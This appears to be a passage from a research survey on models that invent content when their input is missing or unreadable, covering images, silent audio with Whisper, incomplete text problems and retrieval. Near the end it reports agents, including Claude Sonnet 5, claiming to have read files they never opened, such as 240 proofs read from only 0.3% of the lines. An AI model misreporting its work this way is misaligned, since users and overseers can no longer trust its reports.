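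Asadi and colleagues explain this difference by suggesting that GPT-5.1 has two modes of answering. In their account, when the model proceeds as if it had an image, it draws on regularities in the benchmark that it could not easily state. When told to guess, it reasons explicitly from the question and can no longer use those regularities. In another of their tests, merely naming the benchmark in the instructions raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images. This fits their account because it suggests that the model had learned patterns specific to those datasets.

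But Asadi and colleagues changed several things at once when they instructed GPT-5.1 to guess. They told it that the image had been removed, that it should rely on its knowledge, and that it should give a written reason. Any of these changes could have steered the model away from a habitual answer that happened to be right. The prompt also kept the original instruction to answer from the image, which conflicted with the instruction to guess. A useful control would add only a statement that the image was missing. They report no such test, so the drop is only weak evidence for two modes.

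Whatever the cause, benchmark designers who rely on the instruction to guess will miss some questions that a model can answer without the image.

### Whether the results carry over to apps and newer models

Phantom-0's questions presuppose an image, so a model asked about "this chest X-ray" might reasonably take the user's word that there is one. A person who forgot to attach the X-ray would use the same words, so the test matches the failure it is meant to study. Phantom-0 does not measure false abstention, where a model declines to answer even though the image is present. Because every question lacks its image, a model that always declined would get a perfect mirage rate of 0%.

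The missing system prompt matters more for consumer apps, where developers add instructions such as Anthropic's reminder that the user may have forgotten to upload an image. Asadi and colleagues noticed that models in the common apps acknowledged missing images more often than the same models called directly. But when they added the words "Number of attachments: 1", mirages became about as frequent in the apps as in direct calls. This observation is informal, since they give no figures for the apps. It is still worrying, because an app that records an attachment and then loses the file could put the model in the same situation.

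Phantom-0 also tested models from 2025, and several have successors. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, gave 28 later models 1,116 questions about laboratory results, first with the images and then without. In only 2,888 of the 31,248 replies without images, or 9.2%, did a model say that the image was missing and withhold an answer. The rates for individual models ran from 0% to 51.2%. Six of the models show the spread:

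| Model | Correct with images | Correct without images | Reported the missing image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0% | 12.8% | 51.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2% | 19.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.2% | 24.5% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.6% | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 0.8% |

All percentages are shares of the 1,116 questions.

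Subtracting 9.2% from 100% does not give the mirage rate. Han and colleagues told the models to read "the question and images carefully" and to return an analysis and a final answer in a fixed format. They counted a guess with a caveat about the missing image as an answer, whereas it would have been a success under Phantom-0's scoring. They also gave no credit for empty replies, which may have lowered the scores of the Claude models, whose safety filters blocked many of the biology questions. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 500 of the 1,116 questions even with the images.

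Under the same pressure to answer, the models differed widely in how often they reported the missing image. GPT-5.5 did so 13.1% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 15.0%, a large improvement over OpenAI's earlier models. Google's models didn't improve. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported the missing image 1.3% of the time, and Gemini 4 Argon, the most accurate of all 28 models when given the images, did so 0.8% of the time.

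A model can get a low mirage score by withholding answers when the image is missing. GPT-6 Astra kept 37% of its accuracy without images, compared with 57% for Gemini 4 Argon, but Astra withheld an answer on 536 questions because it had no image. It got about 38% of the remaining questions right, while Argon got 31.4% of all the questions right. Astra may have answered the easier questions, but its low score does not mean that it is worse at guessing.

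Open models vary as widely, and a single model can vary by question type. In *OneScene-Bench*, Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B declined no questions when the images were missing. Gemma-4-31B declined all 300 questions about whether views were consistent and 293 of 300 about spatial relations, but only 21 of 700 counting questions. A test with only one of these question types would have suggested that Gemma-4-31B almost always or almost never declines when images are missing.

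### Noise, black rectangles and the wrong picture

In the experiments described so far, the models received no image at all. Replacing the image instead of removing it tests whether models check that their input is intelligible and relevant. The chest X-ray study tested both by replacing every X-ray with the same patch of random noise or the same photograph of a cat.

Gemma-4-26B, which had declined every question about a finding when there was no image, declined 840 times when shown the noise and 1,599 times when shown the cat. In nearly all of its refusals for the cat, it said it could not answer because there was no chest. Mistral-Small-4-119B kept 87.1% of its correct answers with either substitute, and LLaVA-Med-7B, a model built for medicine, kept all of them. Some other models did react to the substitution, but whenever they answered a question about a finding, they said "no", which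 would not help a patient. They apparently recognized that the picture showed no sign of disease, but did not mention that it was not an image of a patient.

Before any corrective training, the ten models in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* produced mirages on roughly 45% to 88% of black images and wrong scans.

Researchers were testing models with mismatched images well before the term "mirage" came into use. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced MM-UPD, a benchmark built from an existing set of multiple-choice questions. One part removes the correct option, another replaces the options with ones unrelated to the question, and the third pairs the question with an unrelated image. For the third part, the researchers dropped questions that would suit almost any picture, paired 356 questions with randomly chosen images, and checked by hand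 that each pair was mismatched.

MM-UPD's main measure is *dual accuracy*. A model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly with the right image and declines to answer with the wrong one. A model that always answers or always declines scores 0, which fixes the weakness in Phantom-0's design. Without a hint that the image might be wrong, LLaVA-1.5-13B and CogVLM-17B both scored 0.0%, though they answered 69% and 63% of the ordinary questions correctly. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, scored 62.4%.

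Miyai and colleagues then told the models to choose a particular option if the image was irrelevant. LLaVA-NeXT-34B's score rose from 53.4% to 72.5%, but GPT-4V's fell to 57.9%, so a warning in the prompt was not a dependable remedy in 2024. Those models are long out of date, but *Dr. No* (2026), a study of ways to make vision-language models abstain, still uses the benchmark.

### Asking for what is missing

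A model that can't read an image should say so and ask for help. If an X-ray is too blurred to interpret, "I don't know" is a safe answer, but "please send a sharper copy" also tells the user how to fix the problem. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 models would ask for this kind of help.

De Min and colleagues adapted seven existing datasets in which a first image is uninformative and later ones are clearer. The first image may show an object hidden behind blocks, a photograph full of noise, or a single stroke of a sketch. The model chooses from a list that includes four possible answers, "I do not know", and one or more requests such as moving the blocks. If it makes a request, it receives the next image and chooses again. A wrong answer or "I do not know" ends the attempt and counts as a failure. To ensure that models needed to ask, the researchers dropped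 the samples that the models often got right at the first attempt. That left 7,557 of 17,909 samples and cut average accuracy on the first image from 32.5% to 6.4%.

According to The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find*, the models averaged 79.8% when shown the clear images from the start and 17.5% when they had to ask for them. With objects hidden behind blocks, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 8.2%. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and o4-mini got none of these hidden-object tasks right and almost never asked anyone to move the blocks. Larger models did not always score higher. InternVL3-1B scored 27.1% overall, and InternVL3-8B scored 12.7%.

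One dataset inflates the averages of OpenAI's models. GPT-5.2 averages 24.8% across seven datasets, but this includes 93.6% on tightly cropped photographs from a public dataset, where it made almost no requests. Its average over the other six is about 13%. De Min and colleagues suspect that the photographs were in its training data.

Choosing a request does not prove understanding either. The Decoder reports that the researchers replaced the sensible requests with absurd ones, such as rewinding the video when the image was a sketch. One version of LLaVA-NeXT then chose requests 49% of the time, up from 37%. Hints in the prompt raised the models' average accuracy to 25.8%, still no better than choosing at random.

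Training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on about 27,000 examples, rewarding a correct answer more than a request for help. The models reached 37.4% and 38.6% accuracy, compared with 34.0% for o4-mini, the best model without this training. When the researchers made the two rewards equal, the model asked for help constantly and its accuracy dropped to 5.4%.

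## Experiments with recordings that contain no speech

Invented output is easier to identify with recordings than with pictures. When a model answers a question about a missing X-ray, somebody has to read the reply and judge whether it is a mirage. The correct transcript of a recording without speech is empty, so any words the model produces are invented. Speech recognition is usually scored by *word error rate*, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. For a recording without speech the divisor is zero, so standard tests leave these recordings out and do not detect such inventions.

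Most of the experiments use Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in September 2022 and that anyone can download. Some newer systems are more accurate, but Whisper covers 99 languages and is still widely used. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, puts downloads of its large-v3 version at about 4.6 million a month, eight times those of its nearest open rival. Fortune (2024) reported that hospitals use tools built on Whisper.

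### How Whisper turns sound into text

Whisper processes sound in 30-second windows. Its software splits longer recordings and pads shorter ones with silence. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps for the original version. The software first computes a spectrogram, which gives the energy of the sound in each of 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. An encoder network then turns the spectrogram's 3,000 columns into 1,500 lists of numbers, one for every 20 milliseconds. A silent window also produces 1,500 lists.

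A second network, the decoder, then writes the transcript one token at a time. It is a language model that predicts each token from the encoder's output and the tokens already written. If the sound contains little evidence of speech, the next token depends largely on patterns the decoder learned from written transcripts. For example, "watching" is likely to follow "Thank you for" whatever the recording contains. The decoder leaves the transcript empty only if it gives the end-of-transcript token the highest probability at the first step.

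Whisper also has an explicit signal for silence. In training, it learned to predict a "no speech" token for segments without speech, in the position where it would otherwise name the language. When Whisper is in use, the software reads the probability of this token but lets the decoder write a transcript anyway. It then decides whether to keep the text. Radford and colleagues found that the no-speech probability alone did not identify speechless segments well enough, so they combined two conditions. By default, the software discards the text of a window only if

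P(no speech) > 0.6 and the average log-probability of the text's tokens is below −1.

The second condition measures the decoder's confidence in its text. An average log-probability of −1 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻¹, or 37%, per token. Suppose the no-speech probability is 0.9, but the decoder writes "Thank you for watching" and gives each token a probability of 0.8. The average log-probability is then ln 0.8 = −0.22, which is above −1, so the software keeps the sentence. OpenAI's *Bugfix*, a later correction to the code, confirms that a window should count as silence only when the text has failed this second condition. The condition keeps real speech when the no-speech probability is wrongly high, but it also keeps any stock phrase that the decoder has learned well.

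Invented text can also affect later output. By default, the software gives the decoder the text of the previous window, so an invented sentence becomes context for the next window.

Some programs that run Whisper lack these safeguards. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, for example, has no setting for either condition. The sample response in OpenAI's *Create transcription* shows that the company's transcription service can return both numbers for each segment, so a programmer who uses it can apply a stricter rule.

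### Where the stock phrases come from

Whisper often invents the same phrases. In *The Sound of Silence*, Healy (2025) collected several from the public discussion of Whisper's code. One user found that complete silence always produced the Arabic for "Translation by Nancy Qunqar". Another got a German credit, dated 2017, for subtitles by the broadcaster ZDF, and a third got Romanian requests to like and subscribe. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found a "Subtitles by" credit at the end of a transcribed interview.

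Whisper seems to have learned these phrases from video captions. Radford and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet, cut into 30-second segments. They removed many poor transcripts, including some that were incomplete or poorly aligned with the audio, but filtering at that scale would still miss some. If a video ends with music while the captions name the subtitler, training on that segment teaches the decoder to produce a credit for music. People rarely read subtitle credits aloud, so Whisper is unlikely to have learned them from accurate transcripts of speech. "Thank you for watching" is weaker evidence of training on captions because people do say it aloud.

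OpenAI has not published the training data, so this explanation rests mainly on Whisper's output. The GDELT Project's *What OpenAI's Whisper Teaches Us About The Dependence Of The Large Models* describes a 2011 Ethiopian news broadcast that contained no appeals to viewers. Both the first large version of Whisper and large-v3 ended their transcripts of it with YouTube-style sign-offs, sometimes repeating one line for several minutes. Radford and colleagues document a closely related error in early versions, which guessed speakers' names, nearly always wrongly, because many training transcripts included names. Brief training on transcripts without names stopped the guessing.

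Whisper's training data included segments without speech, though at a reduced rate. Ahmed and colleagues' Proposition 2 assumes that a model is never trained on invalid inputs. That assumption is false for Whisper, which still invents text when a recording contains no speech. Perhaps the training data had too few segments without speech, or too many of those segments had captions.

### Tests on silence, music and noise

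In January 2025, Mateusz Barański and colleagues reported a test of Whisper large-v3 on a large collection of recordings without speech. They set the language to English, had the decoder always choose the most likely token, and counted any text as a hallucination. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) summarizes the results, reporting that Whisper produced text for 40.3% of the clips. It often wrote thanks, subtitle-style phrases and fillers, but also markers for applause and imitations of animal noises. The markers and imitations describe the sound, though they are wrong in a transcript of speech. The rate also varied with the length of the clip, which suggests that the decoder's step-by-step generation of text contributes to the hallucinations.

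Zolkepli tested five versions of Whisper in September 2026 on 1,810 clips: 42 of a quiet room, 600 of music and 1,168 of other sounds whose labels ruled out a voice. The company Mesolitica had fine-tuned two of the versions for Malay and added non-speech audio to their training. To check that a model that produced no text for these clips could still transcribe speech, Zolkepli also ran all five on 6,267 clips of a synthetic voice speaking phrases that Whisper tends to invent.

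| Version | Words on silence | Words on music | Words on other sounds | Spoken phrases recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| large-v2 | 85.7% | 98.7% | 98.8% | 63.6% |
| large-v3 | 61.9% | 97.0% | 89.9% | 69.8% |
| turbo | 59.5% | 96.7% | 80.7% | 68.0% |
| Malay, from large-v2 | 35.7% | 69.7% | 76.0% | 31.3% |
| Malay, from turbo | 16.7% | 31.0% | 9.3% | 41.1% |

The three OpenAI versions produced output for all 1,810 clips, if a lone full stop counts as output. The music figures may be slightly too high because some of the tracks may contain singing.

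The Malay version of turbo produces far less invented text than turbo, but it also recovers only 41.1% of the spoken phrases, compared with turbo's 68.0%. In another test, it wrote nothing for 58.0% of recordings in which a word or phrase was repeated several times. It seems to have learned to write less rather than to recognise silence. Its empty transcripts of real speech are false abstentions, and a test made up only of silent clips would reward the same tendency to write nothing.

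These rates are much higher than Barański and colleagues' 40.3%. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala also found a lower rate, using clips from the same collection that supplied Zolkepli's other sounds. With Whisper's no-speech filter on, large-v3 produced text for only 21.35% of their clips, against 89.9% in Zolkepli's test. The two selections of clips differ, but the filter probably accounts for much of the gap. Whisper's hallucination rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the settings used.

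The source of the recordings matters even more. Zolkepli ran large-v3 on 8,000 clips from each of several collections and counted the clips on which it got stuck in a loop or wrote words where a speech detector found no speech. The model failed in one of these ways on 54.70% of the clips from AudioSet, which consists of uncut YouTube sound, but on only 0.41% of those from GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube but cuts its clips to the speech. A developer who tests only on clips cut this way will underestimate the problem.

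### Pauses in real conversations

People also pause while they speak. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) audited the version of Whisper that OpenAI offered in spring 2023, using 13,140 segments from AphasiaBank, a collection of recorded interviews. The 437 speakers included people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a control group without it. Each segment was about a sentence long, so nearly all of the input was valid.

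The researchers transcribed every segment twice with Whisper, in April and May. They looked for transcripts that differed between the two runs and were longer than what the speaker had said, and checked those by hand. In 187 segments, or 1.4%, Whisper had added phrases or whole sentences that the speaker never said. One speaker said only that someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a "blood-soaked stroller".

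The audit classified 38% of the invented transcripts as harmful because they contained violence, false claims about people, or false authority, such as made-up web addresses. These harmful inventions appeared in about one segment in 200. If errors occurred independently, a conversation of 100 segments, or roughly 17 minutes, would have a 76% chance of containing at least one invention of any kind. The Swiss German study found invented sentences in 4 of 16 whole conversations. In one, a woman recounted her mother's death and Whisper added a line about "my wife".

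The 1.4% figure is probably too low because of the comparison between runs. Koenecke and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison misses any invented text that was identical in both runs. Stock phrases are the most likely to repeat exactly, so the audit may have missed many of the inventions most typical of silent recordings.

Whisper invented text for 1.7% of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. The researchers suspected pauses, since segments from speakers with aphasia were 41% non-vocal on average, compared with 15% for the control group. Pauses seem to be only part of the reason, however. In the researchers' statistical model, going from 15% to 41% non-vocal raises the odds of invented text by about 28%, and aphasia itself raises them by a further 44%, although the second estimate is less certain.

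Systems from five other companies invented no comparable text on the 187 segments, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. Their test cannot show that, because they had picked the segments on which Whisper failed, and another system might fail on other segments.

OpenAI has improved Whisper since then. When the researchers ran the 187 segments again in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text, 9 of them from speakers with aphasia. In a random sample of 250 segments, they found one new case. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), an adaptation of Whisper for word-for-word transcripts, produced no harmful invented text on the same recordings, though it got stuck in loops on 10 of them. Its developers then removed the loops by deleting any word timed at less than 50 milliseconds. These results concern short segments that mostly contain speech. Large-v3 still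 failed badly on speechless clips in Zolkepli's test almost three years later.

### Screening out silence beforehand

The most direct remedy is *voice activity detection*, in which a separate program finds the stretches of a recording that contain a voice and passes only those to Whisper. A silent recording then never reaches the decoder.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared WhisperX, a version of Whisper with such a detector, with a remedy that changes the decoder's internal activity. For the second, they collected the decoder's hidden states, the lists of numbers that it computes on the way to each token, from two groups of speechless clips. Whisper had invented text for one group and correctly left the other empty. The differences between the groups gave a few directions, the rows of a matrix B, along which the hidden states varied most. The method then removes the part of each hidden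 state h that lies along them:

h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B,

where α sets how much to remove. For large-v3, the researchers chose α = 1, which removes that part completely, and used four directions in one layer of the decoder. This raises the no-speech probability on speechless clips, so the software discards more invented text.

The "always-on" version of the method alters every input. The "gated" version first runs Whisper normally, then reruns it with the change only if the no-speech probability is at least 0.05. The researchers tested both versions on three collections of environmental sounds, and used LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook readings with a clean part and a harder part, to measure how much they worsened transcription of speech. In this table for large-v3, the first column averages the three sound collections, and the others give results for clean and harder speech, in that order.

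| Method | Speechless clips given text | Speech clips discarded | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper's own filter | 47.2% | 0.04% / 0% | 4.06% / 5.87% |
| The same, with a threshold of 0.5 | 46.0% | 0.08% / 0% | 4.15% / 5.87% |
| WhisperX with speech detection | 5.2% | 0% / 0% | 2.67% / 4.74% |
| Gated change to the decoder | 4.1% | 2.86% / 1.40% | 6.17% / 6.57% |
| Always-on change | 0.9% | 10.50% / 11.47% | 12.95% / 13.13% |

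Suppose a recording has 900 windows with clear speech and 100 without any. At these rates, Whisper's own filter would let through 47 windows of invented text and lose almost no speech. WhisperX would let through 5 and lose none. The gated method would let through 4 but lose about 26 windows of speech, and the always-on method would let through 1 and lose about 95.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala regard the gated method as a favourable compromise, and it has the advantage of needing no second model. But by their own figures, a speech detector is the better choice for anyone who can run one. WhisperX was even more accurate than plain Whisper, although it also divides recordings differently, so the detector may not account for all of the improvement.

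LibriSpeech is an easy test for a detector because its audiobook readers speak clearly and steadily. A detector may well discard faint, halting or distant speech, and a result of zero on LibriSpeech does not show how often. A crude cut-off can also discard real speech. The transcription company AssemblyAI lets customers skip files in which the share of speech is below a chosen level, according to its *New parameter and timestamps fix*. At the 10% level in its example, the service would skip a two-minute voicemail with eight seconds of speech.

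Users also have to turn the detector on. Cloudflare runs a version of Whisper for customers, and its guide, *whisper-large-v3-turbo*, lists the speech filter as off by default. Whisper's own code can skip silent stretches when it detects a possible hallucination, but the reference page on Mintlify shows that this setting is also off by default.

Another remedy is to delete commonly invented phrases from the finished transcript, and Barański and colleagues proposed a list of them. A similar list that Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built from one sound collection lowered large-v3's average hallucination rate only from 47.2% to 44.1%. Zolkepli's much longer list exactly matched 53.6% of large-v3's outputs on real clips without a voice, but it also matched roughly a fifth of the outputs on clips with speech. Such a list can delete real speech, since people do sometimes say "thank you", so it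 is safest to use after a detector has found no speech in the recording.

Whatever the method, the user can't tell from an empty transcript whether nobody spoke or the software discarded the speech. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest keeping uncertain segments and marking them for a second transcription or for a person to check. This takes some work, but no speech is lost.

### Training Whisper to write nothing

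Developers can also reduce invented text by changing Whisper itself. Wang and colleagues (2025) traced more than 75% of large-v3's invented text to 3 of the decoder's 20 attention heads, the components that select which earlier information to use. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) reports that they retrained those heads, which cut the rate of invented text on non-speech clips from 99.97% to 15.51% and raised the word error rate by only 0.07 percentage points.

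Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, adjusted the output of Whisper's encoder without changing the model's weights. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents this output as a small number of active features, and shifted the features linked to hallucination. The hallucination rate on non-speech clips fell from 86.88% to 27.33% for large-v3 and from 72.63% to 14.11% for the small version, with a slight loss of accuracy on speech.

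Zolkepli's approach addresses a problem with the Malay versions, which is that a model trained on many silent clips with empty transcripts can lower its loss by writing less in general. Zolkepli therefore added recordings in which a voice actually says the phrases that Whisper hallucinates, so the model has to use the audio to tell whether those phrases are correct.

He merged public lists into 40,891 invented phrases in 100 languages, kept those that had occurred at least twice, and had speech synthesisers read them aloud. He then fine-tuned large-v3 in 33 pairs of runs with the same settings. Both runs in a pair used silent and noisy clips and some ordinary speech, but only one used the 22,845 synthesised phrases. In 31 pairs, adding these phrases reduced the share of real voice-free clips for which the model wrote words. In 32 pairs, it helped the model recover phrases that someone had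 actually spoken.

Adding the spoken stock phrases reduced the share of training clips with an empty transcript from 77% to 47%, so some of the benefit may have come from having more speech of any kind. A third set of runs, with the same amount of ordinary speech in place of the stock phrases, would have separated that effect from the effect of the phrases themselves.

The paper's best model wrote words for 1 of the 42 silent clips (2.4%), down from 26 (61.9%). It wrote words for 47.8% of 4,421 real recordings in which a detector had found no voice, down from 99.9%. Its recovery of spoken phrases rose from 69.8% to 82.7%, partly because the test phrases came from the same synthesisers as the training phrases.

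The model was also worse at ordinary transcription. Its word error rate on LibriSpeech's clean part rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, just above the 4.0% that Zolkepli treats as the limit for a usable model. The best run within that limit still wrote words on 61.1% of the voice-free recordings. Across 58 languages, the best model's average character error rate, which counts letters instead of words, rose from 30.5% to 39.8%. On the evidence so far, retraining is useful alongside a speech detector but does not replace one.

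### Models that answer questions about recordings

Newer audio-language models answer questions about a recording in text or speech, as vision-language models do with pictures. Here too, a question can assume something false about the input. *HalluAudio* (2026), a benchmark for audio-language models, includes the question "What does the speaker say in the recording?" about a clip with no intelligible speech.

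Given a recording of white noise, six of the eleven models in the example invented words. GPT-4o-Audio-Preview produced a passage about rising tuition costs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reported that a woman had asked about a movie. Two open models gave "Thank you for watching!" and "and subscribe for more videos!", so Whisper is not the only model that produces stock phrases from online videos. Step-Audio-2-Mini correctly reported white noise. LLaMA-Omni2-7B invented no words but replied that it had no access to the recording. That reply would mislead the user, who might send the same noisy file again instead of a better recording. This single example was chosen to illustrate an error, so it does not show how often each model fails. Both commercial models also have newer successors.

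*TAD* (2026) tries to correct a related error, in which a model confirms that it hears a sound that is absent. It runs the model twice at each step, once with the recording and once with pure silence of the same length. It then combines the two sets of scores for the next token:

new score = (1 + α) × score with the recording − α × score with silence.

Suppose the question is whether a dog is barking, and α is 1. With the recording, "yes" scores 2.0 and "no" scores 1.5, so the model would answer "yes". With silence, "yes" scores 1.8 and "no" scores 0.5, which shows that the question alone favours "yes". The new scores are 4.0 − 1.8 = 2.2 for "yes" and 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5 for "no", so the answer changes to "no".

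If the recording is itself pure silence, however, the two sets of scores are identical, so the formula returns the original scores and the model gives the same answer as before.

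## Experiments with missing or unreadable text, documents and tool results

In text experiments, researchers can remove anything from a single number to the whole prompt. Removing the whole prompt is like losing an upload. Removing one number from a maths problem leaves the question itself incomplete, even though the model has received everything the user sent. A good reply is much the same in both cases, but a model that does well in one may do badly in the other.

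### Empty and garbled prompts

*Prompting the Unknown* (2024) reproduces replies that GPT-4 gave to an empty prompt in late 2023. One was about human travel to Mars, and another was about the "Blue Wall of Silence", the refusal of police officers to testify against each other. Both read as if a user had asked about the topic. The same version of GPT-4 later behaved differently, possibly because OpenAI had fine-tuned it or added safeguards.

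When the question is missing, a chat model can also write one itself. Its training conversations contain special markers that show where each turn begins and ends. *Magpie* (2024) gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn. The most likely text after that marker is something a user might ask, so the model writes a question and then answers it. Repeating this many times produces a training set without any human-written questions. Models fine-tuned on at most 400,000 examples did better than the official versions, which used more than 10 million, though according to the paper the fine-tuned models may be weaker at reasoning.

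This won't normally happen to someone who sends an empty message, because chat software closes the user's turn and opens the model's before the model starts writing. But Magpie works only because the model has learned what users tend to ask, and GPT-4 may have drawn on the same kind of knowledge when it wrote about Mars.

Nonsense text reaches the model but has no readable content. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) gives two extreme examples of how models respond to it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B first noted that its input looked like random characters, then wrote a single Arabic symbol that was not in the input and repeated it until it reached the output limit. Qwen3-14B interpreted part of its input as the marker that opens a tool call, and filled most of the next 14,774 tokens with that marker before inviting the user to ask a question. These cases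 don't show how often models behave this way, but the Nemotron case shows that a model can recognise garbled input and still fail to stop.

### Questions with part of the text missing

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Many of these are unanswerable for reasons other than missing input, such as a false premise or a request for an opinion. The researchers made the three most relevant datasets from existing maths and science tests by deleting everything before each problem's final question. A word problem might then consist only of "How many apples are left?", as if the user had pasted the last line of a longer text. In other datasets only a fact is missing, such as a dog's weight in a question about its medicine.

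Abstention rates varied widely between datasets. Models abstained on nearly all the questions in one set that have no known answer, but on almost none in MediQ, a medical dataset. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as often as the version with 8 billion.

Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and fell even in maths and science, where reasoning training helps most. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention rate stayed the same or fell. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing details.

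The researchers also followed Tülu 3, an open family of models, through its stages of training. After basic text prediction, the models learn from example replies, and in this stage they became much less likely to abstain when the text lacked key details. The researchers suspect that few of the examples had details missing, the gap that Ahmed and colleagues describe in Proposition 2. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers then reduced abstention across the benchmark, as it did in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*.

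These scores depend on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which classified each reply as an abstention or not and matched human labels on 88% of a sample. It also counted replies with a caveat as abstentions, so the tested models asked for the missing text less often than the scores suggest.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, made a more controlled comparison. They call a premise missing if the question has exactly one valid answer only when that premise is included. In 582 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they deleted one number. In 300 simpler problems, they attached the question to the wrong story, which tests relevance. For example, a text about Paco's cookies ends by asking how many pencils "she" has.

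| Model | Abstained: wrong story | Abstained: one number missing | Tokens: one number missing | Tokens: complete problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 46.9% | 202 | 212 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 98.3% | 44.0% | 219 | 246 |
| o1 | 99.0% | 55.7% | 838 | 348 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 84.3% | 16.5% | 3,246 | 1,226 |
| s1.1-32B | 57.0% | 16.0% | 5,024 | 1,896 |

All five models detected a wrong story far more often than a missing number. A developer who tests only with obvious mismatches will therefore overestimate how well a model detects faulty input. None of the five declined more than 0.5% of the complete GSM8K problems, so they were not overly cautious.

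The last three models in the table reason at length, and they wrote more than twice as much when a number was missing. DeepSeek R1 spent several minutes on the question "What is the value of a?" and answered 2. Fan and colleagues found that such models often detected the gap early but kept returning to the question and guessing what the user meant. The fairest comparison, between s1.1 and the model it was built from, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, is consistent with AbstentionBench's results. But o1 abstained more often than GPT-4o, so the harm seems to come from particular ways of training models to reason, not from reasoning itself. All of these models are several generations old.

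### Blank, damaged and unopened documents

*olmOCR 2* (2025) reports that a bug had excluded every blank page from the training data for olmOCR, a model that transcribes scanned pages. The resulting model invented text when given a blank page. The developers fixed the bug and retrained the model. Its benchmark scores did not change, so the problem could not have been detected from those scores.

Blank pages can also make a model repeat text endlessly, as silence does with Whisper. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that vision-language models used to transcribe documents for a training set were prone to this on blank or unclear pages. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a test of software that converts documents into structured text, describes models filling empty table cells with a zero or some other entry. An invented zero is worse than endless repetition in one respect, because someone reading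 the table would not suspect it.

Damaged pages are harder to score than blank ones because some of the text is still there. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) studied historical Uruguayan documents and argues that models can do well on clean modern scans partly by predicting likely words, but that this prediction produces hallucinations on badly degraded pages. The usual measure, character error rate (CER), can hide this problem. If a model invents a 20-letter name on a page of 1,000 characters, the error rate rises by only about two percentage points, even though the name may be the only thing the reader wanted.

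*Seeing is Believing?* (2025) introduced KIE-HVQA, a benchmark that uses degraded document images to test whether models invent text when they can't read the original. The benchmark in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) instead uses fully legible text in which some characters have been altered. A model that "corrects" the altered words has ignored readable input, so a sharper scan would not prevent the error.

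Part of a document may also never reach the model. Many programs extract the text of an office file before passing it on, and some read only the main body. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) shows a manual whose header, footer and footnote are visible on the page but absent from the extracted text. The model then answers from the rest without indicating that anything is missing. It can hardly detect the omission, because the text it receives looks complete.

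Tool-calling agents can also miss input because they usually have to open files themselves, and a file that an agent doesn't open is not in its context even if it is on the disk. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 5 had 240 mathematical proofs to review. It opened one file, read 0.3% of the lines and told the user that it had read all 240 in full. It missed all three errors planted in the proofs. In another run, an agent claimed to have read every ticket and linked record in a backlog when it had left 413 files unopened. These two examples don't show how often this happens, but both are input hallucinations about files that the agent could have opened.

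*EduWild* (2026), a study of teachers' chatbots, deliberately created a similar gap by giving the chatbot the names of a teacher's attachments without their contents. The study also instructed the chatbot never to claim that it had opened a file, and told it that a file name can indicate a topic but not a date or a grading rule.

### Searches that miss the answer

Many systems search a collection of documents and add the best-matching passages to the context before the model answers. This is called *retrieval*. The passages may be readable and on the right topic but still lack the answer, in which case the input has arrived and only a fact is missing. *Sufficient Context* (2024) labels each set of passages by whether the answer can be inferred from it. It then sorts the model's replies into correct answers, abstentions and hallucinations. This separates two kinds of wrong answer. If the passages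 were sufficient, the model misread them, but if they were insufficient, it should have abstained. (As printed, the instructions for one of the automatic labellers have the definitions of "sufficient" and "insufficient" the wrong way round, so anyone who reuses them should check.)

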